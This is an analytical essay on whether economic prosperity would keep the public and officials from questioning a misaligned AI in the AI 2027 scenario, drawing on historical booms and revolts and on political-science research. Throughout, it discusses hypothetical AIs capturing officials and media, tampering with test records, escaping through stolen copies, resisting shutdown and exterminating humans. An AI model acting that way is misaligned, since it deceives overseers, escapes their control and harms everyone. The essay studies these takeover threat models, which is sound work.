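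Russians did complain about losses they could see, even as the country prospered. In January 2005 the government replaced free bus travel and other benefits with small cash payments, and pensioners blocked roads in many cities until it offered them more. Russians also told pollsters throughout the decade that corruption was widespread, yet they approved of Putin anyway. That is closer to forgiving corruption than to failing to notice it.

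Treisman's results support premise 3 and the idea that a boom helps whoever is in charge. They give less support to premise 4, because people can approve of a president and still want him investigated. The Russian government evidently didn't trust its popularity to protect it, or it would have had less reason to take over NTV. In 2028, Agent-5 never has to find out whether popularity alone would protect it, because its benefits and its influence over officials arrive together.

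### China's satisfaction surveys

China has had the longest boom of the five, and its people have given pollsters the most favorable answers. Edward Cunningham, Tony Saich and Jesse Turiel of Harvard reported surveys of more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016, when the economy grew by more than 9% a year. Satisfaction with the central government rose from 86% to 93%. Satisfaction with township governments, the lowest level, rose from 44% to 70%.

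People who praised the central government could still be furious about a particular failure, even when the economy was growing fast. In 2008, when China's economy grew by almost 10%, baby formula containing the chemical melamine made about 300,000 children ill and killed six. The dairy company Sanlu had received complaints for months. It told city officials in early August, days before the Beijing Olympics, and the public found out only in September. Zhao Lianhai, whose son had fallen ill, organised other parents to demand compensation and answers, and in 2010 a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

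Seeing what happened to Zhao might also make people careful about what they tell pollsters. Researchers use list experiments to measure how careful people are. They randomly divide people into two groups and show one group a few harmless statements, such as "I like to travel". The other group sees the same statements plus "I support the government". Each person says only how many statements are true of them, so nobody reveals an answer to the sensitive one. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.4, about 60% of people support the government.

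Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg ran four such experiments in China for a 2019 study. Direct questions produced 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points more support than the lists did. The gap was especially large among wealthy and urban people, so some of the Chinese who had gained most from the boom were among the most guarded. In a 2024 article, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that support was above 90% with direct questions but only 50% to 70% with lists. Their experiments also suggested that fear of repression kept about 40% of people from protesting.

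List experiments may exaggerate how much disapproval people hide. Timothy Frye and colleagues ran them in Russia in early 2015 and found that Putin's high ratings were mostly sincere. In later work they warned that people tend to report too few items on longer lists, which makes a popular leader look less popular than he is. The true figure for China could therefore lie between the list estimates and the ordinary polls, or below the list estimates if some people don't trust the lists' anonymity.

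Even 50% to 70% support is more than many elected governments have. A majority of Chinese people probably do support their government, and three decades of rising incomes are an obvious reason. But if fear alone keeps 40% from protesting, contentment has not made repression unnecessary in China. Its people also have no other party to vote for, so a survey can't show what they would do if they had one.

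### How close the cases come to Agent-5's boom

None of these governments produced growth close to that in the race ending. AI 2027 notes that the modern economy doubles about every twenty years and that the fastest-growing countries, such as China, have sometimes doubled their economies in less than ten. The robot economy in the scenario would double in about one year.

| Case | Growth per year | Who gained | Control of the news |
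|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1933–1938 | About 8% | Most of the unemployed, though consumer goods were limited | Complete, by the state |
| Brazil, 1968–1973 | About 11% | Mainly the rich and the middle class | Private owners under censorship |
| Peru, 1991–2000 | 4% | Most people when inflation fell, though about half were still poor in 2000 | Most television bribed by the end |
| Russia, 1999–2008 | About 7% | Most people | State control of national television from the early 2000s |
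| China, 2003–2016 | More than 9% | Nearly everyone, very unequally | Strict, by the state |
| Race ending, 2028 | Perhaps 80% | Most people in 2028, nearly everyone by late 2029 | Captured by early 2030 |

If Americans believed that Agent-5 was responsible for the gains of 2028, they could be more grateful than any of these publics, because the gains are faster and broader. Agent-5 has less control of the news than most of these governments at the start, but at least as much by the end. By early 2030, the American public is in roughly the same position as the Chinese public, except that it is ruled by AI and is much richer.

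By December 2027 the boom has hardly begun, so the closest comparisons are with countries before a boom or early in one: Germany in 1934, Peru in April 1992 and Russia in the autumn of 1999. In all three, support rose before most people were better off, though in Germany the rise is clear only in towns near the new motorways, compared with other towns. Germans had been promised prosperity, Peruvians were fed up with their politicians, and Russians were afraid of bombings. Americans in December 2027 have new apps, high hopes and a frightening rival in China. On this evidence they could well rally behind their government within weeks, but their own financial gains would be only a small part of the reason.

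### Why surviving governments mislead

These cases are also a biased sample, because anyone looking for popular governments that prospered and got away with wrongdoing will find some, whether or not prosperity helped them do it.

Examples of prosperous governments that escaped scrutiny don't by themselves show that prosperity protected them. If 100 governments were doing something terrible, half of them during a boom, and prosperity made no difference, 40% of each half might escape scrutiny. A historian could still fill a long and convincing book with the 20 prosperous governments that escaped. The book would leave out the 30 that didn't escape despite a boom and the 20 that escaped without one.

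Lists of successful autocracies often leave out governments that survived without delivering results. *Democracy, Autocracy, and Performance Legitimacy*, from the Stanford research centre CDDRL, names China, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Singapore as autocracies or weakening democracies that have delivered results. North Korea belongs in the comparison too. Its government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, although it had hardly any results to point to.

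Governments that last longer also have more time to preside over a boom and take credit for it. Von Soest and Grauvogel (2017), in *Identity, procedures and performance*, count claims of economic success as part of how authoritarian governments justify their rule, even when nothing has really improved. A government that has controlled the schools and newspapers for thirty years can make prosperity look more important to its survival than it was.

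The bias could run the other way for secrets. Historians know about the Brazilian epidemic and the Peruvian bribes because somebody eventually exposed them. If a booming government ever kept a secret the way Agent-5 does, so well that nobody thought to look, that case would be missing from every list.

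## Prosperous publics that turned on their rulers

Prosperity has often failed to protect governments. South Koreans forced their military rulers to accept free elections in 1987, when the economy was growing by more than 12% a year. Kuwaitis drove out a prime minister ten months after the state had promised every citizen a cash gift. Many political scientists think prosperity makes people harder to rule without their consent. If they are right, Agent-5's boom should eventually have led to more scrutiny.

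### How prosperity could make people more demanding

In his classic 1959 paper *Some Social Requisites of Democracy*, the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset found that richer countries were more likely to be stable democracies. His explanation, which became known as modernisation theory, was that growth brings schools, cities and a larger middle class. Educated people find politics easier to follow, and people with secure incomes can join unions and associations independent of the government. Lipset also warned that the upheaval of rapid development could produce extremism, and the changes he had in mind were far slower than those in the scenario's 2028.

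Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel put more weight on values in their 2005 book *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*. They argue that people who worry about food and safety tend to want order, while those who take survival for granted care more about running their own lives and having a say. The second group is therefore readier to sign petitions, join demonstrations and criticise those in authority. This is close to the opposite of premise 4, since it implies that people would ask more questions as they became more secure.

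A luxurious basic income should remove the fear of poverty as well as any job could. But Inglehart thought that people form their basic values mostly before adulthood, so a society changes mainly as the young replace the old. Consensus-1 releases its weapons about two years after Agent-5's boom begins, before anyone born during the boom could grow up.

### Revolt after improvement

Alexis de Tocqueville, the French political writer, wrote in 1856 that France had been growing richer before the revolution of 1789, and that the revolution was strongest in the regions that had improved most. He thought a bad government is in most danger when it starts to reform, because people endure a grievance while it seems inevitable but find it intolerable once they can imagine being rid of it.

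In a 1962 article, the American political scientist James Davies argued that revolutions tend to come when a long period of improvement ends in a sharp reversal, because people keep expecting more after their incomes stop growing. Suppose incomes have grown by 10% a year for five years, from $10,000 to about $16,100. People expect about $17,700 the next year, but a recession cuts their income to $15,300. They still earn much more than the original $10,000, but 14% less than they expected.

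Davies's theory predicts too many revolutions. Many countries, including the United States after 1929, have had a slump after a long boom without one. The theory also gives little reason to expect a revolt in the race ending, where the boom never falters. But if disappointment depends on expectations, a boom that big could disappoint people without a recession. People who expected growth of 80% and got 40% would have 22% less than they expected, a bigger gap than in the example above.

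### What happens to rich dictatorships

In 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi argued that dictatorships did not generally become more likely to turn into democracies as they grew richer. In their view, most rich countries are democracies because wealth keeps existing democracies from falling. In their data, no democracy had fallen in a country with an income much above $6,000 per person, in 1985 prices.

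An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose every dictatorship, rich or poor, has a 2% chance each year of becoming a democracy. Poor democracies have an 8% chance each year of becoming dictatorships, and rich ones never do. In the long run, only about 20% of poor countries will be democracies, but nearly all rich ones will be, even though wealth did not make dictatorships more likely to become democracies.

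Boix and Stokes (2003), in *Endogenous Democratization*, disagreed. They concluded from data going back to the nineteenth century that Chile, a dictatorship with an income of $3,400 per person in 1985, was more likely to become a democracy than Benin, a dictatorship with about a third of that income. Both countries held free presidential elections within six years, so this pair doesn't settle the matter.

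Daron Acemoglu and colleagues raised a different objection in 2008. Perhaps events centuries ago made some countries both rich and democratic, and neither caused the other. To allow for this, they compared each country with itself over time, using an equation that in simplified form is

*d*ₜ = *a* × *d*ₜ₋₁ + *b* × *y*ₜ₋₁ + *c* + *e*ₜ.

Here *d*ₜ is a country's democracy score, from 0 to 1, in one period, and *d*ₜ₋₁ is its score in the previous period. *y*ₜ₋₁ is the natural logarithm of its income per person in that previous period. *c* covers everything about the country that stays the same, such as its colonial history, and *e*ₜ covers worldwide shocks and chance. If *b* is above zero, countries tend to become more democratic after they grow richer. Acemoglu and his colleagues found no such effect in the decades after 1960.

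*Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (Treisman 2014) applied the same equation only to countries that were not yet democracies, using data from 1820 to 2008. Income still made no clear difference from one year to the next. Over 20 years, though, *b* was 0.22 and *a* was 0.10. The total effect, *b* / (1 − *a*), is about 0.25, so a country with ten times the income of another would eventually score about 0.58 higher.

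Treisman thinks the delay is largely due to the rulers. Faster growth helps a dictator stay in power, and the society it has changed gets a chance to become more democratic only when he leaves. The best evidence comes from rulers who died of natural causes, because politics rarely determines when that happens. In the decade after such a death, richer countries moved further towards democracy than poorer ones, whereas income made no difference in decades when no ruler left.

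Treisman lists 21 rulers under whom income rose above $6,000 per person. In 16 cases, the country became more democratic in the decade after the ruler left. Three of the other five countries made large moves towards democracy at other times, including Chile, which did so just before Pinochet stepped down. The remaining two, Libya and Saudi Arabia, made no such move, and both depended on oil revenue. That fits rentier state theory, though two countries are very little evidence.

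These results suggest that a boom lasting about two and a half years would strengthen whoever was in charge. Agent-5 also has no natural lifespan, and when it leaves in 2029, the successor it helped design takes over, so its departure doesn't give anyone an opening.

Most of this research is about dictatorships, but the United States is a democracy when the boom begins. Przeworski and Limongi found that rich democracies tend to survive, which would reassure Americans in 2027, but none of the democracies they studied had a superintelligence advising its officials.

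### South Korea in June 1987

South Korea's economy grew by 12.7% in 1987, according to Macrotrends' *South Korea GDP Growth Rate 1961-2024*. Inflation was low. President Chun Doo-hwan was a general who had taken power in a coup, and his troops had massacred protesters in the city of Gwangju in 1980. A newspaper survey of middle-class Koreans in May 1987 found that 85.7% thought it more desirable to protect human rights, even if that reduced economic growth.

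That January, police had tortured a student, Park Jong-chul, to death. In April, Chun suspended talks on letting voters choose the next president directly. In May, a group of Catholic priests revealed that officials had covered up the details of Park's death. Opposition groups then called a national protest for 10 June, the day the ruling party was to nominate Chun's friend Roh Tae-woo to succeed him.

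Cho (2024) reports in *Seeds of Mobilization* that about 240,000 people in 22 cities took part that day. By 26 June the crowds had grown to about 1.8 million in 33 cities, though the Global Nonviolent Action Database puts the number at one million. According to the database, middle-class people who had held back until then joined the June rallies. On 29 June, Roh promised direct elections.

Prosperity had given the government reasons not to shoot. Seoul was due to host the Olympics the following year. The New Republic's *Seoul Searching* reported at the time that manufacturers thought television footage of tear gas hurt exports. Chun ordered the army to mobilise on 19 June but changed his mind within hours.

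Cho argues that growth first strengthened the dictatorship and later undermined it. The ruling party at first gained votes where the government built large industrial complexes. But the complexes also brought workers together in factories, dormitories and cramped rooming houses, where they got to know one another and student activists sought them out. During the strikes of July and August 1987, counties with a complex had more protests than others, especially those with older complexes. The expansion of universities had a similar effect on students.

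This is strong evidence that a boom doesn't keep people quiet indefinitely. It is weaker evidence about the first two years of a boom, since Korea's rapid growth had begun in the 1960s. Many voters also stayed loyal to the government. Roh won the presidential election that December with about 36% of the vote, when the two main opposition leaders ran against each other.

### Chile's plebiscite of 1988

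Augusto Pinochet, who had seized power in Chile in 1973, lost it through a vote that his own constitution required. On 5 October 1988, about 56% of voters rejected giving him another eight years as president. The economy had collapsed in 1982, but by the time of the vote it was growing by about 7% a year and unemployment had fallen a long way.

Despite the recovery, about 45% of Chileans were still poor in 1987. So Chile suggests that growth alone does not win people over, but it is weaker evidence that satisfied people turn on their rulers. Many of the 44% who voted for Pinochet after 15 years of torture and disappearances may have done so because of the economy.

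More than a dozen opposition parties had agreed to campaign together, and they signed up voters and organised their own count. For 27 nights before the vote, each side had 15 minutes of free television time. The opposition used much of its time for cheerful advertisements promising that happiness was on its way. Felipe González and Mounu Prem later estimated that the advertisements somewhat increased the no vote in places with more television viewers. On the night of the vote, before the government had admitted defeat, the head of the air force told reporters that the opposition had won, which made the result much harder to deny.

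### Kuwait's cash gift

Of these cases, Kuwait comes closest to the race ending, where people are wealthy, work little and get their income from the state. Most employed Kuwaiti citizens work for the government, and health care and education are free. In January 2011 the emir gave each of the 1.12 million citizens 1,000 dinars, about $3,570, and free basic food until March 2012, according to Gulf News' *Kuwaiti ruler grants $4b, free food to citizens*. The gifts officially marked a set of national anniversaries, but RFE/RL pointed out that parliament approved the money one day after protests broke out in Egypt.

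Kuwaitis liked the gift. A 24-year-old port worker who had bought a laptop and a camera told The National that the gift was more than his monthly salary. Protests began within weeks anyway, and *Kuwait's Black Monday* (Coates Ulrichsen, 2011) says the gift failed to quiet demands for reform.

The protests became much more popular after August, when news emerged that two members of parliament had received $92 million in their bank accounts. Prosecutors were soon investigating 16 members, nearly a third of the elected total, over allegations that the government had paid $350 million in bribes for their votes. Tavana argues in *Leave! Contentious Politics in Kuwait during the 'Arab Spring'* that the movement against the prime minister, Sheikh Nasser, lacked broad public support until then.

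Twenty-six opposition members wanted to question Sheikh Nasser in parliament, which could have led to a vote to remove him. The government blocked the questioning in mid-November. On 16 November protesters and opposition members broke into the parliament building, sang the national anthem and left. Tens of thousands of people joined a rally the following week, and Sheikh Nasser resigned on 28 November.

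Kuwaitis evidently took the money and still wanted to know where the rest had gone. They may have felt entitled to ask because Kuwait is the only Gulf state where parliament, rather than the ruling family, oversees the oil reserves. That fits the earlier suggestion that people watch money more closely when they feel it is theirs.

The protesters had limited demands and limited success. The Christian Science Monitor noted that they were not calling for an end to the monarchy. The opposition won a majority in February 2012, but the constitutional court dissolved the new parliament after four months and the emir changed the electoral law. Tavana describes the parliamentary opposition as still weak years later.

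### Indonesia when the growth stopped

Indonesia's President Suharto stayed in power for three decades while the economy grew by about 7% a year. The official poverty rate fell from about 60% in 1970 to 11% in 1996. His children became extremely rich through state contracts and monopolies, and this was widely known. Indonesia ranked worst in Transparency International's first ranking of countries by perceived corruption, published in 1995.

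The Asian financial crisis reached Indonesia in the second half of 1997. The currency lost most of its value, food prices soared, and the economy shrank by 13% in 1998. An assembly full of Suharto's supporters gave him another term in March, but in May the government raised fuel prices and security forces shot dead four students at a protest in Jakarta. More than 1,000 people died in the riots that followed. Students occupied the parliament grounds, Suharto's ministers deserted him, and he resigned on 21 May.

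Corruption that people had put up with for years became a main charge against Suharto within months, which fits the pattern Davies described. The change suggests that growth had protected Suharto, but so had the army, whose leaders were no longer willing to fight for him.

Agent-5 could be in the same position as Suharto if economic growth ever stopped. People who had laughed at the sceptics might start saying the same things. But Agent-5 is much better than Suharto at running an economy, and Consensus-1 kills everyone before the growth ends.

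### Security in exchange for silence

People in communist Europe kept quiet for decades without being especially content. In *The Soviet Social Contract and Why It Failed* (1993), the political scientist Linda Cook described an exchange in which the Soviet government gave workers secure jobs, cheap food and housing, and fairly equal pay, and workers stayed out of politics. The contract was unwritten, so Cook examined whether Soviet leaders acted as if they were bound by it. Under Leonid Brezhnev (1964–1982), they mostly did, and they kept spending to protect jobs and keep prices low even when this damaged the economy.

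Soviet leaders had good reason to worry about prices. In 1962 the government raised the price of meat by about 30%, and workers in Novocherkassk struck and marched. Troops shot more than 20 of them dead. The state then kept the official price of meat almost unchanged for nearly three decades. When Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms threatened workers' security in the late 1980s, hundreds of thousands of miners went on strike, at first over complaints as basic as a shortage of soap.

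Czechoslovakia had a more comfortable version of the same bargain. After Soviet tanks ended the reforms of 1968, the government let people buy cars and build weekend cottages but punished those who talked about politics. In a 1975 open letter to the country's leader, Gustáv Husák, the playwright Václav Havel wrote that the authorities welcomed this retreat into private life because it kept people's minds off public affairs.

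Havel's best-known example, from his 1978 essay *The Power of the Powerless*, is a greengrocer who puts a sign saying "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. He does it because he might get into trouble if he didn't, not because he cares about the workers of the world, and everyone who walks past knows this. A count of such signs would have made the government look popular.

By the autumn of 1989, fewer than 2,000 people had signed Charter 77, Czechoslovakia's main human rights petition. On 17 November, police beat student demonstrators in Prague. Within ten days, hundreds of thousands of people had filled the city's Letná plain and much of the country had stopped work for two hours. By the end of the year, the dissident Václav Havel was president. People's opinions can hardly have changed that fast, but the Soviet Union would no longer send tanks, and people could now see how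 many others agreed with them.

In late 2029 of the race ending, leaders and managers are somewhat like Havel's greengrocer, because they keep performing jobs that no longer matter. If some of them secretly feared Consensus-1, the events in *AI 2027* would look much the same. But the greengrocer knew what he was hiding and from whom. Most people in the race ending seem to believe that the AIs are safe, so they would have no hidden opinion to reveal if the pressure to conform lifted.

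### What these publics had

In each of these countries, people had an organised opposition to join and something specific to be angry about. In most, they also had a date on which to act and years to prepare. Treisman makes a related point in a later review, arguing that development affects politics when a disruptive event triggers its effects, and that in middle-income countries the result depends on how citizens coordinate.

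| Case | Organised opposition | Trigger | Date to act | Time beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1987 | Students, churches, unions and opposition parties | A student's death by torture and the cover-up | The nomination of Chun's successor | About 25 years of fast growth |
| Chile, 1988 | An alliance of more than a dozen parties | The vote itself | The plebiscite | 15 years of dictatorship |
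| Kuwait, 2011 | Youth groups and members of parliament | Alleged bribes | The planned questioning of the prime minister | Decades of oil wealth and elections |
| Indonesia, 1998 | Mainly students | Economic collapse and the shooting of students | None fixed in advance | Three decades of growth |
| Czechoslovakia, 1989 | A small dissident movement and students | Police violence | A general strike | Two decades under Husák and his successor |
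| Race ending, 2028–2030 | A discredited group of AI sceptics | None until early 2030 | The election of November 2028 | About two and a half years |

These cases are as biased a sample as the list of governments that escaped scrutiny, because they leave out organised oppositions that lost. Singapore grew very rich without voters ever removing the ruling party. Cho accepts that a strong state can delay the effect of development for a long time, or perhaps prevent it, and gives China as an example.

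The race ending still has an opposition party in Congress, and the backlash of October 2027 comes close to the 1987 protests in Seoul. But Korea's priests could describe how a student had died, and Kuwait's prosecutors had bank deposits to investigate. The circumstantial evidence against Agent-5 in December is much harder to understand than either.

Americans are due to elect a president in November 2028, when Agent-5 has been open to the public for only a few months. An election gives discontented people a chance to act together, but contented voters can also use it to reward the government. The race ending doesn't mention the result. In the slowdown ending, which has a similar boom, the Vice President wins easily.

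The public in the scenario lacks time more than anything else. AI 2027 says that a century passes inside the Agent-5 collective in the first half of 2028, but for humans it is only six months. That is too short to raise a new generation, build a movement or outlive a ruler, and faster economic growth wouldn't reduce the time any of these takes.

### Prosperity without jobs

Modernisation theory may not apply to Agent-5's boom for another reason. In Lipset's account, and even more in Cho's, people become independent partly through how they earn their money. A Korean welder learned to organise because he worked beside hundreds of other welders. A person who lives on a payment from the state may have as much money but has no workmates. Cho also cites research showing that middle-class people who work for the state are less likely to support democracy, and a basic income would make nearly everyone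 dependent on the state.

The special economic zones of 2028 could have been an exception. Like Korea's industrial complexes, they bring many workers together, and at first the robot economy needs those workers. But the workers have very high pay and shares in the companies, and Agent-5 gives them detailed instructions through their phones and glasses. By the end of 2028 the zones are making a million robots a month. The workers have perhaps a year to organise before the robots can replace them, whereas Korean workers had more than two decades.

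This reply is less convincing for the first year of the boom. Lipset and Inglehart were explaining how people become educated and assertive, and Americans in 2027 already are. An accountant who has run a union branch still knows how to run one after she loses her job, and she has more free time. If she stays quiet in 2028, it is more likely because she is satisfied, believes Agent-5 is safe, or has nothing definite to protest about.

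The Kuwaitis also depended heavily on the state, but they turned on their rulers anyway. However, they still did work that the country needed. Coates Ulrichsen reports that customs officers and oil workers went on strike in the months before the prime minister fell and did real damage to the economy. By late 2029 in the race ending, hardly anyone is left whose strike would affect Consensus-1.

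## Whether public pressure would have changed what officials did

Kuwait's protesters got rid of their prime minister partly because members of parliament took up their complaint. Angry Americans would have needed officials to do the same. According to premise 5, officials do not question Agent-5 when nobody presses them to. But the public's contentment mattered only if pressure would have changed what those officials did.

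### Whose opinion counts

Political scientists have argued for twenty years about whether the American government follows ordinary people's opinions. Martin Gilens collected survey results on 1,779 proposed policies from 1981 to 2002, estimated how many poor, middle-income and well-off Americans favoured each one, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. The three groups mostly wanted the same things, so he concentrated on policies where their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Support among the well-off made adoption of these policies more likely, while support among the poor seemed to make no difference. In 2014 Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence on policy.

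If true, that makes it less likely that angry voters could have stopped Agent-5, but several researchers disputed it. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, questioned whether the evidence supported a conclusion about causes, since rich and average Americans' preferences were so similar. Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) quotes another team's finding that the rich and the middle class agree more than 90% of the time, and that the rich win only slightly more often when they disagree. Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, stood by the original view that ordinary citizens often get what they want, but mostly because economic elites want it too.

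The most damaging criticism comes from Enns (2026), *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, which argues that Gilens created the result by leaving out the policies on which the groups agreed. The well-off liked some of the remaining policies more than the poor did and liked others less. Within each set, more support among the poor made adoption more likely. But the policies the well-off liked more passed more often and tended to have less support among the poor, so the pattern vanished when Gilens combined the two sets, an example of Simpson's paradox. When Enns simulated a country in which rich and poor had equal influence, Gilens's method estimated that the poor had no influence and the well-off had about three times their true influence.

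Enns's correction doesn't show that the two groups are equally powerful. In his corrected equation, a policy that half of poor Americans favoured had about a 20% chance of adoption if the well-off liked it less than the poor did, and about a 45% chance if they liked it more. Enns considers the evidence on what this gap means inconclusive. Raising the poor's support from 50% to 80% would increase the 20% chance only to about 28%. So public opinion probably affects policy, but the support of a large majority is far from guaranteeing adoption.

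The "well-off" in this research are families at about the 90th income percentile, such as a married couple who both teach school in California, not people like OpenBrain's owners. Enns thinks the super-rich probably do have too much influence, but says these data can't measure it. He does find that policy follows the general public's preferences even after allowing for what organised business wants.

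### Quiet politics

Politicians seem to follow public opinion more closely on issues the public is paying attention to. In a 2012 article, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion with policy on 39 questions across the American states. State policy matched the majority's wishes only about half the time, but it was more likely to match when the issue was prominent.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls the politics of obscure issues "quiet politics". In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), he argues that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience is how much the public cares about an issue. He mainly studied the rules for company takeovers in Europe and Japan. According to Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011), business leaders in the four countries he studied generally got the rules they preferred, on a subject that few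 voters followed.

*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) explains that people can follow only a few issues at once, and that voters influence a government only when it thinks they are paying attention. On other issues, politicians tend to defer to experts, many of whom work for the companies concerned. News coverage can change this by making an issue prominent, but business can win even then. In Switzerland, united business groups lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay, but helped turn opinion against an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small firms.

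This is the best support for premise 5. The leaked memo makes Agent-4 front-page news in October 2027. By mid-2028 people are arguing about how to share the wealth, and the AI's goals have become a quiet issue on which officials defer to Agent-5, the best expert they have ever met. Public contentment could have helped quiet the issue, but so could boredom with false alarms. FAOS (2021) describes research showing that businesses use various strategies to keep politics quiet, and Agent-5 would presumably be good at all of them.

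However, companies also have power that doesn't depend on public inattention, because governments avoid harming firms that the economy needs, even when nobody lobbies them. Culpepper cites research on Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's government taxed foreign banks heavily after the financial crisis but kept its bargains with German carmakers because the country's growth depended on them. By 2028 the United States depends on OpenBrain far more than Hungary ever depended on BMW, so officials might protect the company even from an attentive public.

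American AI policy in 2025 and 2026 shows both effects. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) reports that more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy, and that Congress almost unanimously rejected a ban on state regulation. President Trump then gave the industry much of what it wanted by executive order, perhaps because few people were voting on the issue. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted in February that most voters wanted to go slowly on AI but that it was not yet a top issue. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that local candidates had already won votes by opposing AI, while the President's adviser David Sacks warned that a reversal on AI investment could cause a recession. That warning would be much more persuasive in an economy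 growing at 80% a year.

### What the anger of October achieved

The scenario tests premise 5 in October 2027, when the public does press officials. The resulting Oversight Committee splits 6–4 in both endings, but in opposite directions, so two members changing their votes is enough to reverse the outcome. In *AI 2027*, public pressure can therefore make a halt possible but can't ensure it.

In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Harms doubts that the public pressure was very strong. In the scenario, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and he comments that "the vast majority of people still aren't taking it seriously." This seems too harsh, because few issues ever reach 20% on that question. Immigration topped Gallup's list in February 2024 with 28%, and it dominated that year's election.

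Harms makes a better point about how politicians respond to pressure. He expects leaders who are used to managing people to think that AI needs better oversight, not that they need a fundamentally different kind of AI. The White House responds this way in October when it sets up the committee. A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A suggests another way public anger could lead to the wrong response. The reader argues that once AI is the biggest issue in an election, the candidate with the simplest solution wins, and the simplest may be for the government to take over the AI companies. A government that owned Agent-5 might have even less reason to look for faults in it.

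Critics also disagree about whether the scenario should have shown more public anger. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that the scenario hardly considers what would happen if AI replaced most white-collar workers. A commenter replied that the four months between July and November 2027 are too short for widespread disorder. In the scenario, unemployment has risen by only one percentage point, so this replacement has barely begun. If it had come sooner, protests outside the committee's meeting might have changed its decision, which had a margin of only two votes.

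### A version in which officials act

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variant of AI 2027 in which the President does shut down Agent-4. In this version, OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind. One of the rivals' AIs removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. Protests follow, and Congress passes a long-debated bill requiring AI companies to give the Department of Energy their most advanced models for testing.

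When the Agent-4 memo leaks that October, the President orders Agent-4 and a rival company's AI to test each other. Agent-4 tampers with its records, so the results are ambiguous, but government experts still judge it more likely than not to be misaligned. They publish a redacted report, and the President orders OpenBrain to turn Agent-4 off.

The anger helped in this version, since Congress had failed to pass the bill until people died. But the President also has a published estimate of the danger and another AI to rely on, so he gives up much less by shutting down Agent-4. He has neither in *AI 2027*. This version also assumes a somewhat more competent government, so it doesn't show that tests and a rival AI would be enough.

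Even then, the shutdown fails, because Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and in November it spreads across the internet. Meeting all of the protesters' demands in October would have been too late.

### The refusal of November

In November, when the President turns down China's offer of a pause, people are not yet contented, so prosperity can't be his political cover. Majority support for talks may have been shallow, but he doesn't seem to consider it at all.

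In reality, Vice President JD Vance has expressed similar doubts about stopping. He had read *AI 2027* when Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Gyges takes this as proof that the scenario failed to make the White House take a pause seriously. Another commenter found it encouraging that a vice president would consider a pause at all. The President in the scenario has less excuse than Vance, because China is asking for the pause.

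### Three readings of prosperity's part

The November refusal is strong evidence against the view that officials would have questioned Agent-5 without prosperity. Public anger may still have been growing, and another leak in December might have changed two votes on the committee. But prosperity would have had to prevent that change within a few weeks, before most of the benefits had arrived.

A second interpretation is that prosperity was one of several causes, any of which could have kept officials quiet. The others include rivalry with China, officials' dependence on Agent-5's advice, their affection for it, and its control of the evidence. How much prosperity added depends on how strong the others were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivalry had a 70% chance of silencing officials, dependence 60%, and control of the evidence 80%, each independently of the others. The chance that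 at least one succeeded is 97.6%, and adding prosperity with a 50% chance raises this only to 98.8%. If the other three had only a 30% chance each, prosperity would raise the total from 66% to 83%.

The scenario's text fits the stronger numbers better. The causes also change over time, because the 2029 peace deal removes the rivalry with China. Comfort could therefore matter more in the last year than in 2027, but by then the AIs have also captured the government and the media.

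On the third reading, prosperity is a consequence of Agent-5's influence over officials. Agent-5 gains that influence first, then uses it to run the economy, and people become contented because it runs the economy well. Its influence would then explain both the boom and the lack of questions, so the questions would not return if the boom ended. Harms's account is close to this. He thinks humans have basically lost once Agent-5 can influence the people who are supposed to control it. He expects opponents of AI to become a minority in 2028 and then fall silent for fear of ostracism.

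The third reading explains most of what happens after December 2027, but the second better explains December itself. On either reading, prosperity explains little of the outcome unless humans could still have changed it in 2028 or 2029.

### Whether resistance in 2028 could still have mattered

*AI 2027* says that humans had "probably" lost their chance of control by the end of 2027, but several details suggest that humans still posed some threat to the AIs. In December, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup but does not, because humans could still likely "pull the plug". In mid-2028, it needs human permission for major decisions and human workers to build its factories. Consensus-1 also waits a long time before betraying humans, which implies that it is not yet certain to succeed.

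There are also few robots at first. At the end of 2028 the special economic zones are making a million a month. If output then doubled every year, they would make about 17 million more in 2029. If Congress had refused to create the zones, or generals had insisted on keeping humans in the loop, the AIs could have been much weaker physically for a year or more.

Resistance could also have gone badly. Agent-5 might have launched its coup early, with odds that were worse than it wanted but still good. Harms expects that well before this stage, a misaligned AI would have escaped its data centres and prepared to retaliate against any shutdown attempt. If he is right, trying to shut Agent-5 down would have failed even in December.

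Public contentment may therefore have led humanity to miss a small remaining chance to stop Agent-5 in 2028, when there were still few robots. This is the strongest case for prosperity as political cover, but it is much weaker than the claim that prosperity kept Agent-5 in power.

An election would not have come in time to help much. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* argues that the real choice on AI will come in the primaries, because every general-election candidate will talk about caution. In the scenario, voting in those primaries would start just after humans had probably lost control of AI.

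### Scrutiny that starts by itself

If the public isn't worried enough to press officials to act, some checks could still operate. For example, the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates civil aircraft accidents whether or not the public is angry about them, and publishes its findings.

An inquiry that begins automatically by law also spares an official the political risk of starting one himself. If he tries to stop it, his rivals can ask why.

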